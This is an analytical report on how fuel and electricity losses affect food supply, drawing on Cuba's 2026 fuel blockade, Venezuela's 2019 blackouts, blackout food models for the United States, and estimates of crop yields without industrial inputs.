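Cuba's fuel blockade affected its food supply within about six weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Fuel Blockade Taking 'Increasingly Severe' Toll on Cuba, UN Says* (2026) reported the UN's first warning on 13 February. The truck studies predicted that shops would empty within a few days, but the effect in Cuba was much slower because the country kept some electricity, deliveries and domestic oil.

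The two fuel shipments that ACAPS described would together replace Cuba's usual imports for only about 12 days. About 30,000 barrels came from the United States, and a Russian tanker brought 700,000 barrels of crude oil, which small tankers had to take to a refinery in Havana before anyone could use it.

By mid-May, the lack of shipments had severely reduced Cuba's reserves, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Cuban state media reported in June that about 1,400 megawatts of generating capacity were idle because smaller power plants had no diesel or fuel oil. Larger plants needed spare parts that nobody could transport.

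Counts of the grid collapses conflict. Cuba Headlines, a news site critical of the government, reported three more after the three in March, on 6 July (Jimenez, 2026, *Massive Blackout*), 10 July (Torres, 2026, *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout*) and 14 July (Castillo, 2026, *Cuba Faces Another Nationwide Power Outage as Energy System Crumbles*). Dominican Republic Post's *Grid failure plunges Cuba into nationwide blackout* (2026) reported another in early August.

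The collapse on 18 September brings the total to eight, which matches the count in Morales (2026), *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026*. But CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) reported at least six, and Castillo called the 14 July collapse only the fifth. Some counts may leave out collapses that did not reach every part of the island. The long daily cuts probably matter more for food than the exact number of collapses.

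### From lost fuel to missed meals

Much of Cuba's food has to pass through a port, because the country imports more than 90% of its cereals. ACAPS found that the fuel shortage hampered port operations and transport from the docks to warehouses. In June, state media reported that 170 containers of essential goods were stranded for lack of fuel.

Other food never reached Cuba because shipping companies feared breaking US sanctions. OHCHR reported that suspended services had affected more than 2,900 tonnes of food aid, enough to give a million people half a kilogram a day for almost six days. The state media report attributes the drop in bread supply to "logistical and payment hurdles" in buying wheat. More diesel alone would not have solved either problem.

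Transport within Cuba is now very expensive. *Widespread Hunger in Cuba* (Gomez, 2026) summarises reporting by the news organisation The New Humanitarian that an ear of maize a farmer sells for 30 pesos costs 200–250 pesos in Havana. One truck driver said a round trip to the capital takes about 80 litres of diesel and costs over 200,000 pesos.

Gomez attributes the whole price increase to transport, but whether transport explains it all depends on how much the truck carries. A 200,000-peso trip adds 200 pesos to the price of each ear if the truck carries 1,000 ears, which would explain the increase. It adds only 40 pesos if the truck carries 5,000 ears, which might weigh a tonne and a half. Unless loads are very small, spoilage, traders' margins and other costs must account for much of the rest.

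Some food in Cuba now travels by horse-drawn cart or on bicycles modified to carry sacks, according to a report by the Food Monitor Program, a Cuban non-governmental organisation (described in Hernandez, 2026, *Cuba's Food System Faces Collapse*). A horse-drawn cart could not replace a refrigerated truck on a long journey.

Slow deliveries and long power cuts also spoil food. US food-safety agencies advise that perishable food in a closed fridge stays safe for only about four hours without power, a much stricter limit than Toronto's. A fridge can hardly keep such food safe when the power is off for 20 hours a day. Families would then have to buy meat and milk in small amounts and eat them quickly, which is harder if shops receive them only occasionally.

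About 72% of Cuba's irrigated farmland depends on electric or diesel pumps, according to ACAPS. The fuel shortage also stopped some farmers from preparing their land during the main planting season for maize and rice. ACAPS expected this to reduce the maize harvest in June–August and the rice harvest in April–July. Farm losses therefore affected people's food months after the oil stopped, while ports and trucks had problems almost immediately.

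Many of the same problems make cooking difficult. Cubans rely heavily on rice and beans, which both need cooking. Jessica, a single mother of three in Havana, told The New Humanitarian that she turns to instant soup or bread when power cuts stop her from cooking.

Water is also scarce in Cuba. Around a million people depended on water trucks in April, according to UN News' *Cuba energy crisis* (2026), and ACAPS reported that nearly 72,000 people in Holguín province received water less than once every 20 days. By June, the national water system had only 37% of the fuel it needed, according to UN figures quoted in Kornbluh's *Cuba's Humanitarian Crisis* (2026).

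### Food that people cannot afford

Many Cubans now go hungry even where shops have food. ABC News' *Charity-run kitchens in Havana feed a growing number of Cubans* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that private shops sold imported goods that had been scarce a few years earlier. But a carton of eggs cost 3,200 pesos, roughly a retiree's monthly pension. A doctor's monthly salary of up to 15,000 pesos would buy fewer than five cartons.

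Prices are rising faster than before the oil cut-off. They rose by over 13% in 2025, according to ACAPS, and by 28% in the year to September 2026. Kornbluh quotes a UN figure of an 18% increase in food prices, but it has no stated starting date, so it can't be compared directly with either of these.

The fuel shortage also reduced people's incomes. Airlines from several countries stopped flying to Cuba, tourism fell sharply, and workers lost jobs in tourism and transport. Families that lost income would struggle to buy food even if their local shops had plenty.

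Estimates of poverty in Cuba differ widely, probably because the sources define it differently. ACAPS cites around 30% of people in extreme poverty, while the Cuban Observatory for Human Rights, a Madrid-based group critical of the government, puts it at 94%. Acento's *El hambre en Cuba alcanza niveles preocupantes* (2026) reports that 66% of Cubans earn less than the roughly $14 a month needed for a basic basket of food.

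### Hunger before the oil stopped

Many Cubans were already eating too little before 2026. In 2024, 29% ate two meals a day and 4% ate only one, according to ACAPS, which attributes this to inflation, food shortages and power cuts.

ACAPS reports that food production also fell by more than half between 2021 and 2025, partly because farmers had less fuel. Some crops fell even further between 2020 and 2024, according to government data cited by Gomez: rice by 62.3%, beans by 60.2% and citrus fruit by 82.7%.

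Hurricane Melissa hit eastern Cuba in October 2025. It affected more than two million people and damaged about 160,000 hectares of crops, according to ACAPS's *Cuba* (2026). When the oil shipments stopped ten weeks later, some eastern provinces were still repairing buildings and relying on food aid.

This earlier decline makes one of the most striking figures for 2026 hard to interpret. OHCHR refers to a "reported" 60% decrease in food production as a result of fuel shortages, but gives no source or starting date. If production had already halved by 2025 and then fell by another 60%, only a fifth of the 2021 level would remain:

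0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

That is possible, but it would be an extraordinary collapse, and the 60% may include some of the decline before 2026.

Surveys of missed meals suggest a smaller change. The Cuban Observatory for Human Rights found in August 2026 that eight in ten people had skipped at least one meal a day over the previous six months, up from seven in ten in 2025. The group may want to make the government look bad, but it would have had the same motive in both years. However, the survey counted people who skipped one meal a day together with those who skipped two, so hunger could have become much more severe without raising the figure much.

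IBTimes UK's *'One Meal a Day'* reports that around 40% of Cubans eat one meal a day or less, which would be ten times the share recorded in 2024. The article credits the figure to unnamed UN experts but does not mention a survey or say how they arrived at it.

The 40% figure does not appear in the OHCHR statement of 8 June or in DevelopmentAid's *UN experts condemn new US sanctions on Cuba amid deepening humanitarian crisis* (2026), which reports a later statement by UN experts. Without an original source, the figure is unverified. The August survey doesn't settle whether it is correct, since a person who skips one meal a day may still eat two.

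### The dispute over the cause

According to IBTimes UK, the US government says its sanctions target the Cuban government and businesses linked to the military, not ordinary citizens, and that Havana is ultimately responsible for the country's economic problems. It demands that Cuba release political prisoners, reform its economy and change how it governs. In a July report, the State Department described Cuba as a threat to US national security.

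The Cuban government blames the United States. The state media report in June called the blockade a form of "collective punishment". President Miguel Díaz-Canel acknowledges that living conditions are worse but denies that most Cubans are vulnerable, according to *Díaz-Canel's Pledge to "Leave No One Behind" Clashes with Rising Poverty* (Nunez, 2026).

Some Cuban critics of the government instead emphasise the role of GAESA, a large military-run conglomerate. In 14ymedio's *Gaesa is Denounced Before the UN for Limiting Access to Food* (2026), the Food Monitor Program accuses GAESA of controlling food resources and limiting access to them. GAESA dominates the shops that sell food for foreign currency, which most Cubans don't have.

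The timing supports parts of both accounts. Production fell and many people went short of food well before January, so the new oil restrictions cannot have caused the whole crisis, but they clearly made it much worse. Satellite measurements, which depend on neither government, show that Cuba's nighttime light fell by about 35% between February and March.

The Cuban and US governments share the blame for Cuba's food problems both before 2026 and since. ACAPS notes that older US sanctions limited farmers' access to fertiliser, seeds and spare parts. Economists cited by IBTimes UK also blame low productivity and state control of major industries, which continued after the oil shipments stopped.

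### What kept both places from famine

None of the UN statements about Cuba describes a famine. In a country of about nine million people, the famine threshold would mean at least 1,800 deaths a day, and nobody has reported anything close to that. The child deaths that OHCHR describes resulted from a lack of medicines and medical supplies, not from starvation.

Severe hunger in some districts is harder to rule out. The surveys count meals but do not measure calorie intake or child malnutrition, so they cannot be used to assign Cuba an IPC phase. Fuel shortages also make it difficult for aid workers to reach remote areas and collect data there.

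Aid helped, but it reached only a minority of Cubans. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) assisted around 500,000 people between January and March, about one Cuban in 18 (WFP, 2026). By June, the UN estimated it had reached about a million people with food and medical help. Lack of fuel was the main obstacle, and thousands of tonnes of food were waiting to be distributed. In late June, the WFP approved a $116 million plan for Cuba until 2030, according to Diario de Cuba's *Para una Cuba con hambre, el PMA aprueba un plan* (2026).

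State rations have become much smaller. Gomez reports that the government chose 1,913 of the country's more than 12,000 ration shops to serve vulnerable people. The monthly ration is five pounds of rice, one pound of sugar and one pound of beans. That is roughly 11,500 kcal, enough to feed one person for about five and a half days at 2,100 kcal a day.

Some Cubans go to soup kitchens. One charity in Havana has identified about 12,500 vulnerable people, and hundreds queue outside its kitchen each night. *El hambre en Cuba alcanza niveles preocupantes* (Pradas, 2026) reports that the state runs more than 4,400 canteens, but that on many days some serve only white rice and broth. Volunteers at a church kitchen told Pradas that they sometimes had to turn hungry people away.

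Money from relatives abroad makes a large difference to the families who receive it. Alina, a 60-year-old statistician in western Cuba, and her husband together earn the equivalent of about $18.50 a month. She spent $38 of remittances, more than twice that income, on one purchase of sugar, rice, chicken, yogurt and an avocado. But power cuts can interrupt transfers, and ACAPS found that even families with money from abroad were struggling to cover basic costs.

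Emigration is one source of that money, and it also leaves fewer people to feed. ACAPS estimates that Cuba's population has fallen by at least 18% since 2021. The same amount of food would provide about 22% more per person, which is far too little to offset a halving of domestic production. The emigrants also include some of the farmers, drivers and engineers Cuba needs.

Most Cubans are still fed, but aid and rations alone don't provide enough food to explain this. Commercial imports and what remains of local farming must provide much of the rest, while domestic oil and occasional fuel shipments keep some trucks and power stations running. Nobody has measured how much each of these helped.

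Puerto Rico had far more outside help for its size. It could draw on US federal relief, and its residents could move to the mainland without a visa. Repair crews, fuel and food came from places with working power and ports. Food was often hard to get, but ships could arrive even while the island's grid was down.

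## What do models say about a national blackout lasting months?

No large modern country has gone without most of its electricity for months, so estimates of what would happen to its food have to come from models. Blouin and colleagues describe theirs, published in 2024, as a first attempt to quantify how food availability worsens as a blackout goes on. It is a system-dynamics model, which means that it simulates stocks and the flows between them, one step of time after another. The basic rule is simple bookkeeping:

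stock tomorrow = stock today + arrivals − departures

The stocks might be flour in a warehouse or diesel in a depot. The model's five infrastructures (the grid, liquid fuels, the Internet, transport and the workforce) limit how fast food can move from one stage to the next. When a flow slows down, the stocks delay shortages.

The five also depend on each other. A blackout stops fuel pumps, and the lack of fuel stops trucks. *The consequences of large-scale blackouts* (Jehn, 2024) gives two less obvious examples from the German parliamentary study. Electric trains that stop on the line would block the diesel trains that might replace them. Grid operators need working communications to coordinate a restart, but the phone network would have thousands of flat batteries that the weakened grid could not recharge all at once.

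### How stocks delay hunger

A much smaller model with invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a country's warehouses hold 10 days of food, its shops 4.5 days and its homes 3 days. A partial blackout cuts food production to 40% of normal, and trucks can make only 70% of the usual deliveries from warehouses to shops. People keep buying and eating as usual for as long as they can.

Each day the shops receive 0.7 days' worth of food and sell one day's worth, so their 4.5 days of stock lasts 4.5 ÷ 0.3 = 15 days. Households then cover the shortfall with the three days of food in their cupboards, which lasts another 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 days. From day 25, people eat 70% of their normal diet. Meanwhile, the warehouses receive 0.4 days' worth of food each day and send out 0.7, so they are empty after about 33 days. From then on, people can eat only what the country still produces, which is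 40% of normal.

Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Normal diet until | Next | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 25 | 70% until day 33 | 40% |
| Twice as much food at home | Day 34 | | 40% |
| Twice as much food in warehouses | Day 25 | 70% until day 67 | 40% |
| Production at 60% | Day 25 | 70% until day 100 | 60% |
| Trucks at 50% | Day 15 | 50% until day 100 | 40% |

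Larger stocks delay hunger but don't change how much people eat in the end, which depends on production. With fewer trucks, hunger starts ten days earlier, even though the warehouses still hold food on day 99.

Modellers also have to decide how shortages combine. Suppose a factory has 40% of its usual power, 80% of its staff and 90% of its packaging. If only the scarcest input limits production, the factory makes 40% of its normal output. If each shortage reduces output further, it makes 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 29%. The first rule suits a factory that can bring its staff in whenever it has power. The second is more accurate if people miss shifts at random, including the few shifts when the machines could run. Over a long blackout, a choice like this could affect the results more than the exact size of any stock.

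### The test on Venezuela's blackouts

Blouin and colleagues tested their model on the blackouts that hit Venezuela in 2019. FSIN, an international network that analyses food crises, counted four major national blackouts that year, which left most of the country without electricity for several days. Venezuela is unusually vulnerable to a single failure because the Guri hydroelectric complex has traditionally supplied about three-quarters of its power, according to Argus Media's *Venezuela blackout cuts oil flow, mutes protests*.

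The first blackout lasted from 7 to 14 March. On 25 March, a brush fire at a Guri substation caused another blackout, which affected 20 states and the Caracas area. A few days later, soon after power had returned to most of the capital, another began at the same substation.

Failures in Venezuela's blackouts spread much as the model assumes. The blackouts paralysed the oil industry, and companies that depended on refrigerated storage and transport lost the most, according to *Blackouts savage Venezuela's tattered economy*, an AFP report in Deccan Herald. *Amid the Blackouts, Remaining Businesses Barely Survive* (Caracas Chronicles, 2019) describes a small supermarket run by a contributor's uncle, where the voltage was often too low to start the fridges. Its generator had broken down twice in three weeks, and poor telecommunications had reduced its sales.

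Most of the published damage figures are in money. The head of Venezuela's main business federation estimated that the economy lost about $200 million for each day of blackout. Caracas Chronicles gives an estimate of $210 million for the food industry in March, or about $7 per person in a country of 30 million where the minimum wage was about a dollar a week. Dollar losses are a poor measure of lost calories, because a kilogram of beef costs far more than a kilogram of rice but contains less energy.

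Caracas Chronicles' *The Price Tag of the Blackout* (2019) says that many people went hungry or sick for days after the first blackout, but does not say how many. It also cites a health organisation that counted 19 deaths among dialysis patients, and a doctor who reported at least 24 other hospital deaths directly related to the lack of electricity.

Blouin and colleagues conclude that the Venezuelan case demonstrates the model's predictive validity, and Jehn writes that the model accurately reflects the observed effects. Both are verbal judgements rather than measures of error. Jehn is also a colleague of some of the modellers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit group that studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, so Jehn's opinion is not independent.

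The data available for checking a model against Venezuela are poor. The government had published no nutrition data since 2007, according to FSIN. Kerber, Duncan and colleagues used satellite images of night-time lights to map the blackout in Caracas in March 2019, and Twitter posts to study how people reacted. Their maps give modellers an independent measure of the lost electricity, but they don't measure the loss of food.

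Venezuela's food supply was also failing before the blackouts. *The food security and nutrition crisis in Venezuela* reports that 80% of households in the most recent national survey were food insecure. Farmers had sown only 17,500 hectares of rice by April 2019, a third of the area a year earlier. Blackouts reduced the water they could pump, but a few weeks of power cuts are unlikely to explain a fall of two-thirds.

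PRI's *Blackouts threaten death blow to Venezuela's industrial survivors* (2019) reports that a Nestlé baby-food factory stopped during the first blackout and again two weeks later, when the company sent its workers home until May. A union leader blamed the second stoppage on very low sales, because one package cost about a week's minimum wage. A model that attributed both stoppages to the lack of power would predict the fall in output correctly but miss part of the cause.

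Even with perfect data, a one-week blackout could not test most of what matters in a year-long one. In all five versions of the small model above, people eat normally for at least 15 days, so the versions give the same result for the first week. Venezuela's blackout was deeper than the one in that example, and its stocks were probably smaller, so it did test how quickly shops and cold stores fail, but not what happens once national grain stocks run low, spare parts run out or farmers miss a planting season.

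The later blackouts allow a harder test. A modeller could set the model's numbers using only the first blackout, then see whether it predicts the effects of the others. Even this would test the model in only one country, and an unusual one for judging the United States. Viscidi and Graham (2019) write in *Blackouts in Venezuela* that electricity rationing had become routine there over the previous decade. Venezuelan shopkeepers and families therefore had years of practice at coping with power cuts, which most Americans lack. But American firms have more money for generators and repairs, so it isn't obvious which country would do worse.

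### Two American scenarios

Blouin and colleagues then applied the model to the United States. In one scenario, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, and engineers restore it within a few weeks or months. In the other, a nuclear electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) affects most of the mainland, and recovery takes a year.

| | Cyberattack | HEMP |
|---|---|---|
| Initial damage | Severe damage to the US grid | About 60% of grid availability lost |
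| Recovery | A few weeks or months | About a year |
| Food consumption | Falls substantially | Below half the earlier calorie level if recovery is slow |
| Outcome | Probably enough calories for everyone if people share food equally | Famine possible |

The 60% figure and the fall below half come from Jehn's account of the HEMP scenario, which has an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the recovery. Food availability falls that far only in the pessimistic version.

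Repair time seems to decide the outcome, and the stocks in the small model help to explain why. They come to 17.5 days of food in all. Suppose that a blackout at first cuts food production by 60%, that production then recovers at a steady rate, and that trucks can deliver whatever food there is. The total loss is half the initial loss multiplied by the length of the recovery:

60-day recovery: 0.6 × 60 ÷ 2 = 18 days of food

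365-day recovery: 0.6 × 365 ÷ 2 = 110 days of food

The stocks would cover nearly all of the first loss, but the second would still leave the country short of about 92 days of food. If a government spread that shortage evenly over the year, people would eat 75% of their normal diet. If they instead ate normally until the stocks ran out, their diet would drop suddenly to about 45% of normal after about a month. That drop is roughly as deep as the one Jehn describes, though such simple arithmetic cannot confirm a detailed model.

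The severity of a fall to "half the earlier level" also depends on whether that level measures food supplied or food eaten. The American food supply, including what people later throw away, is more than 3,500 kcal per person per day. Half of that is about 1,750 kcal, and families could eat closer to that full amount by wasting less. If the earlier level instead means a diet of 2,350 kcal, half is only 1,175 kcal. Both are below the 2,100 kcal that marks the upper limit of IPC Phase 3, but a population could bear 1,750 kcal for far longer than 1,175 kcal.

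The 60% loss may be too large or too small. If the blackout were only regional, as the Electric Power Research Institute expected, much more of the country could send food. The German study considered a complete loss of power over a smaller area. Jehn guesses from the study's descriptions that food availability in that case would probably follow the pessimistic American curve, or that society might even collapse. The German researchers did no modelling and, according to Jehn, thought that predictions beyond the first week were mostly impossible with the knowledge available then.

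### Equal shares and national averages

The more hopeful result, for the cyberattack, depends on equal sharing. That is a demanding condition in a blackout, because sharing takes trucks, fuel, staff and communications, which are the same things the blackout has disrupted. Someone has to know where the food is and which towns have none. A country might therefore have enough calories on paper for weeks after some of its cities had begun to go hungry. (How many people might die under unequal sharing is a separate calculation.)

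Jehn points out that the model treats the country as a whole. The German study, by contrast, predicted few problems in some places and severe ones in others. A 60% loss of power could mean that every town has electricity for about ten hours a day, or that two-fifths of the country has normal power and the rest has none. The first would probably be much easier to live with, because bakeries could do a lot with ten hours a day. Jehn suggests one model that divides the country into regions and another that separates richer from poorer households.

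In the small model, average food consumption across the country stays normal until day 25. A national average would not show the effects of panic buying, so many households could run out of food well before then.

### Looting, rationing and maize

Fear of disorder can reduce the food supply even if no disorder occurs. A week after the first Venezuelan blackout ended, a shopkeeper in a Caracas market told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that he was ordering half as much stock as usual because he feared that hungry people would start looting. If every shop in the small model held half as much food when the blackout began, people would start to eat less after about 18 days instead of 25.

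Some of that fear was justified. At least three people died in riots in the state of Zulia during the first blackout. But Zulia was one state, and the country was already in a severe economic and political crisis, so the riots are weak evidence of how soon disorder would start elsewhere. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, a review of extreme risks, notes that the public's response to a long blackout is harder to model than the blackout's direct effects. It cites a prediction that people would stockpile petrol and bottled water as well as food.

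Rationing, by contrast, would make the stocks last longer. If everyone in the small model ate 70% of a normal diet from the first day, the stocks would last 17.5 ÷ (0.7 − 0.4) = 58 days before consumption fell to 40%, compared with 33 days without rationing. The extra 25 days would make little difference in a year-long blackout, but they could be enough to last a country through a two-month one. However, people would be hungry from the start, while the shops still had food, and a government that expected the power back in a week would find this hard to justify.

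The largest potential gain comes from crops that people do not normally eat. In *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) calculate that the maize the United States turned into fuel in 2022 contained enough calories to feed about 600 million people for a year, well over one and a half times the country's population. The soybean oil used for biodiesel could have fed another 50 million. Worldwide, farm animals eat 36% of the calories in harvested crops and return only a small part of them as meat, milk and eggs.

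A model that counts only the food now meant for people would therefore make a year-long blackout look worse than it need be. Judging by weight alone, moving the maize looks feasible. Maize provides about 3,650 kcal per kilogram, so an American living on it alone would need 0.58 kg a day to get 2,100 kcal. For 340 million people, that comes to nearly 200,000 tonnes a day, or about 20 long trainloads.

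Getting the maize from the railway to people's plates would be harder, since someone would still have to grind or boil it. The effects of a blackout could also vary greatly by month, because silos are fullest after the autumn harvest and much emptier by the following August. Maize alone is not an adequate diet for a year, but people could add soybeans, a protein-rich crop that the United States also grows in large amounts.

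### Other models

Most other recent models measure something other than how much people eat. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) compares several ways to estimate how much power cuts reduce gross domestic product (GDP). It is the most closely related in one respect, because it uses real American power cuts: the Texas blackouts of 2021, Hurricane Ian in 2022 and Tropical Storm Isaias in 2020.

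Input-output models start from a table of what each industry buys from the others. In the standard version, an industry's total output equals what other industries use plus what final customers buy:

x = Ax + d

Here x is the list of outputs, A shows how much of each product every industry needs per dollar of its own output, and d is final demand. The choice of version can greatly change the estimated loss. Suppose a bakery spends two cents on electricity for every dollar of bread it sells. Without power it bakes nothing and loses the whole dollar, but a calculation that values the missing electricity at its price records a loss of only two cents. One version in the study therefore gives special treatment to critical inputs, which an industry cannot do without.

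These static models compare the economy with and without the outage but do not track stocks from day to day, so they cannot show when a city would run out of flour. GDP is also a misleading measure of hunger, because a country could lose most of its banking and tourism without anyone going hungry, while losing grain worth much less could cause deaths.

Models of food supply chains tend to be narrower. Idaho National Laboratory's *Food and Agriculture Supply Chain (FASC)* follows a single potato supply chain hour by hour for three years. It is an agent-based model, which simulates the decisions of separate farmers, shippers, frozen-food companies and others. This approach would suit a blackout well, since it could include a processor who closes early or a shipper who finds another route. However, the laboratory built the model to study extreme weather, and it covers only one food.

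*Food supply chain resilience model for critical infrastructure collapses* proposes a model of the whole food supply chain, from farms to consumers, after infrastructure collapses. The model is based on Puerto Rico, which had help from the mainland after Hurricane Maria. That help would be missing in a blackout across the United States.

*Blackout and supply chains* (Ivanov, 2022) analyses how the effects of a blackout spread through company supply chains. It describes disruptions to energy as a gap in research, which had mostly covered earthquakes, fires, strikes and pandemics. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) estimates how much industrial output the world would lose after a nuclear war. Its scenario includes the destruction of cities and factories, so its results would overstate the effect of losing power alone.

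None of these models estimates how many calories Americans would have after months without power, so they neither support nor contradict the results for the cyberattack and the HEMP. The code of the 2024 food model is public, so other researchers could rerun it with different stocks, repair times and rules for combining shortages. They could also test it on Cuba, where power cuts have lasted months rather than days.

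## How much food could the world grow without industry?

A blackout that lasted through a planting season would cut the next harvest and keep some of the last one from reaching people. If only one country lost power, it could try to import the missing food. But in a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, meaning a sudden worldwide failure of electricity that stops most industry, farmers everywhere would run short of fuel and fertiliser at about the same time.

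Moersdorf and colleagues were the first to map how harvests would change without industry. They studied maize, rice, soybean and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories and 61% of the protein in people's diets. They found that yields (the harvest per hectare) would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers used up the remaining fuel and fertiliser. Once those stocks were gone, yields would be 35% to 48% below normal.

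### How the yield model works

The team divided the world's farmland into grid cells about 9 km across at the equator. For each cell they collected the yield in about 2010, the nitrogen and pesticides that farmers applied, the share of land under irrigation, whether farmers used machinery, and the climate and soil. They then fitted an equation to see how yields vary with these conditions:

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

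Here μ is the expected yield in a cell, each x is one of the conditions, and each β is a weight that the team estimated from the data. The equation adds the effects to get the logarithm of μ, so each condition multiplies the expected yield. If losing irrigation leaves 80% of a harvest and losing machinery leaves 70%, losing both leaves 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. The team modeled the scatter of real yields around μ with a gamma distribution, which never goes below zero and allows for a few very high values.

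The team compared yields at the highest and lowest levels of each input, with everything else unchanged. Wheat yields fell by 45% without nitrogen and by 39% without pesticides. Maize yields fell by 40% without irrigation, and soybean yields by 36% without machinery. A wheat field that used the most of both nitrogen and pesticides would keep 34% of its yield (0.55 × 0.61) if it lost both. Most fields use much less, so average losses are smaller.

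### The first year

In the first year, farmers would still have some stocks. Moersdorf and colleagues made these assumptions about what they could use:

| Input | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery | As normal | None |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | About 12% of normal | None |
| Pesticides | About 10% of normal | None |
| Manure | From draft cattle only | From draft cattle only |
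| Irrigation with powered pumps | None | None |

The machinery assumption depends on diesel. The team put the world's above-ground stock at about 147,000 kilotonnes of oil equivalent, a unit that measures fuels by their energy. Farms use about 111,000 kilotonnes of oil products a year:

147,000 ÷ 111,000 = 1.3 years

Farms could therefore run their machines for a little over a year, but only if they got most of the diesel. A normal year of farming would leave 36,000 kilotonnes of diesel for everyone else, including hospitals, waterworks and food warehouses with generators. The team would reserve 172,000 kilotonnes of petrol for essential transport, but most heavy trucks run on diesel.

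Nitrogen would run out much sooner. The team had no count of fertiliser in storage, so they used a forecast that the world would have a surplus of about 14,500 kilotonnes in 2020, compared with yearly use of about 118,800:

14,500 ÷ 118,800 = 12%

That is about six weeks of use at the average rate. The real stock would depend on the month, since warehouses are presumably fullest just before the main planting seasons. The team had no surplus figure for pesticides and assumed a similar share.

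No stockpile could replace lost irrigation. Irrigated land is about a fifth of the world's cultivated area but produces 40% of its food. The team assumed that electric and diesel pumps would stop immediately, which is rather strict for the first year, when tractors would still have diesel.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
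| Soybean | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybean does best at first because it can take nitrogen from the air, but its yields fall sharply once the machines stop. Rice yields fall almost as much in the first year as they do later, probably because so much of the crop depends on irrigation.

### After the stocks run out

Without diesel, farmers would need animals to pull their ploughs. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that there would be one head of cattle for every five hectares and that people would slaughter most other livestock for food. Each animal's manure contains about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, which comes to 8 kg per hectare. Wheat farmers in Quzhou County use about 300 kg of nitrogen per hectare in fertiliser.

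The world had 1.44 billion cattle in 2014, enough to work several times its cropland if each animal worked five hectares. But most were bred for meat or milk, and people would have to train them, make ploughs and harnesses, and get the animals to the right farms. The team assumed that this could be done, and that losses would be higher if it could not.

Yields fall most in the regions with the most industrial farming. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and almost 48% later, while Europe and South America lose about 25% and then 44%. Averaged over both periods, Asia loses 32% and Africa 26%. Some of the most productive areas, such as Central Europe, could lose up to 75% of their yields.

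Many African farmers use little fertiliser or machinery, so losing them would reduce yields less than elsewhere. But their yields are already low, and a 26% loss could cause more hunger in a country with little food to spare than a 48% loss in one that exports half its grain.

### How reliable are these estimates?

The equation explains a fair amount of the variation in yields, but far from all of it. Moersdorf and colleagues fitted it to 80% of the grid cells and tested it on the rest. McFadden's ρ², a measure of fit, was 0.47 for maize, 0.40 for rice, 0.36 for wheat and 0.32 for soybean. The team calls this a good fit, and it is by the usual standards for ρ². But the equation tends to overestimate yields in the poorest fields, which are the ones that most resemble farming without industry.

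The model also compares different places rather than the same place before and after a disaster. An Iowa farmer who suddenly lost a tractor would lack the animals, tools and skills of a Kenyan farmer who ploughs with oxen, and could do much worse at first. But soil that has had fertiliser for decades might stay productive for a season or two without more.

Improved seed is the model's largest omission, left out because no sufficiently detailed global data existed. Most maize farmers plant hybrid seed that they buy each year, and seed saved from hybrids may do poorly. There may also be too few seeds of traditional varieties to plant all of today's cropland. However, farmers who use improved seed also tend to use more fertiliser and machinery, so the model may already attribute part of the benefit of better seed to those inputs.

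The result for rice and pesticides looks wrong. The equation predicts that rice yields would rise by over 10% if farmers stopped using pesticides, which the team suspects may come from mismatched data. If the forecast gave every rice field a 10% boost for this reason, removing it would increase the later loss from 35% to about 41%. The true correction is probably smaller because most fields get less than the highest amount of pesticide, but losing pesticides should also reduce rice yields, which would make the correction larger.

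One step in the calculation may instead make losses look too large. The team compared each cell's predicted yield without industry to its actual yield in 2010, and counted any predicted increase as no change. Suppose two fields of equal size actually yield 4 and 6 tonnes, and the equation predicts 5 tonnes for both under normal conditions. The method would record no change for the first field and a 17% loss for the second. Weighted by production, that is a 10% loss even though neither field has lost any inputs. It's unclear how much this affects the published results.

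Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would be larger than their estimates, since most of what they left out would reduce yields further. An earlier study, which assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, estimated the loss at 60%. A long-run loss between 35% and 60% therefore seems plausible, but all these figures depend on some transport continuing. If farmers could not get diesel or seed, or could not send their crops to the cities, far less food would reach people even in the first year.

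### The fertiliser shortage of 2026

The Iran war of 2026 provided some evidence on what happens when farmers lose part of their fertiliser supply. The Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, closed as the war broke out on 28 February. According to *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, by Arita, Wang and Glauber, this blocked about 21 million tonnes a year of export capacity for urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser. Urea is 46% nitrogen, so the blocked capacity was equivalent to about 9.7 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, or 8% of the world's use.

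Urea prices roughly doubled through April. Other factories could not make up the loss, because fertiliser plants typically run at 85–95% of capacity when prices are high, and a new ammonia plant takes three to five years to build. In a worldwide blackout, undamaged plants could restart once power and gas returned, but any that had to be replaced would be out of production for several harvests.

Farmers also did not share the shortage equally. India fixes the retail price of urea and pays the difference, so its farmers have little reason to use less when the world price rises. Arita and colleagues found that importers without such subsidies, such as Brazil, have to make most of the cuts. Moersdorf and colleagues instead assumed that every field would lose the same percentage of its fertiliser, which would take more international cooperation than existed in 2026.

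The timing of a shortage matters because crops can use fertiliser only while they are growing. S&P Global's *FAO warns of crop yield losses from delayed fertilizer applications* (2026) reports that the closure disrupted up to 3 million tonnes of fertiliser trade a month as planting seasons approached. IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) reports that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels by mid-September, although a sulphur shortage kept phosphate fertiliser scarce.

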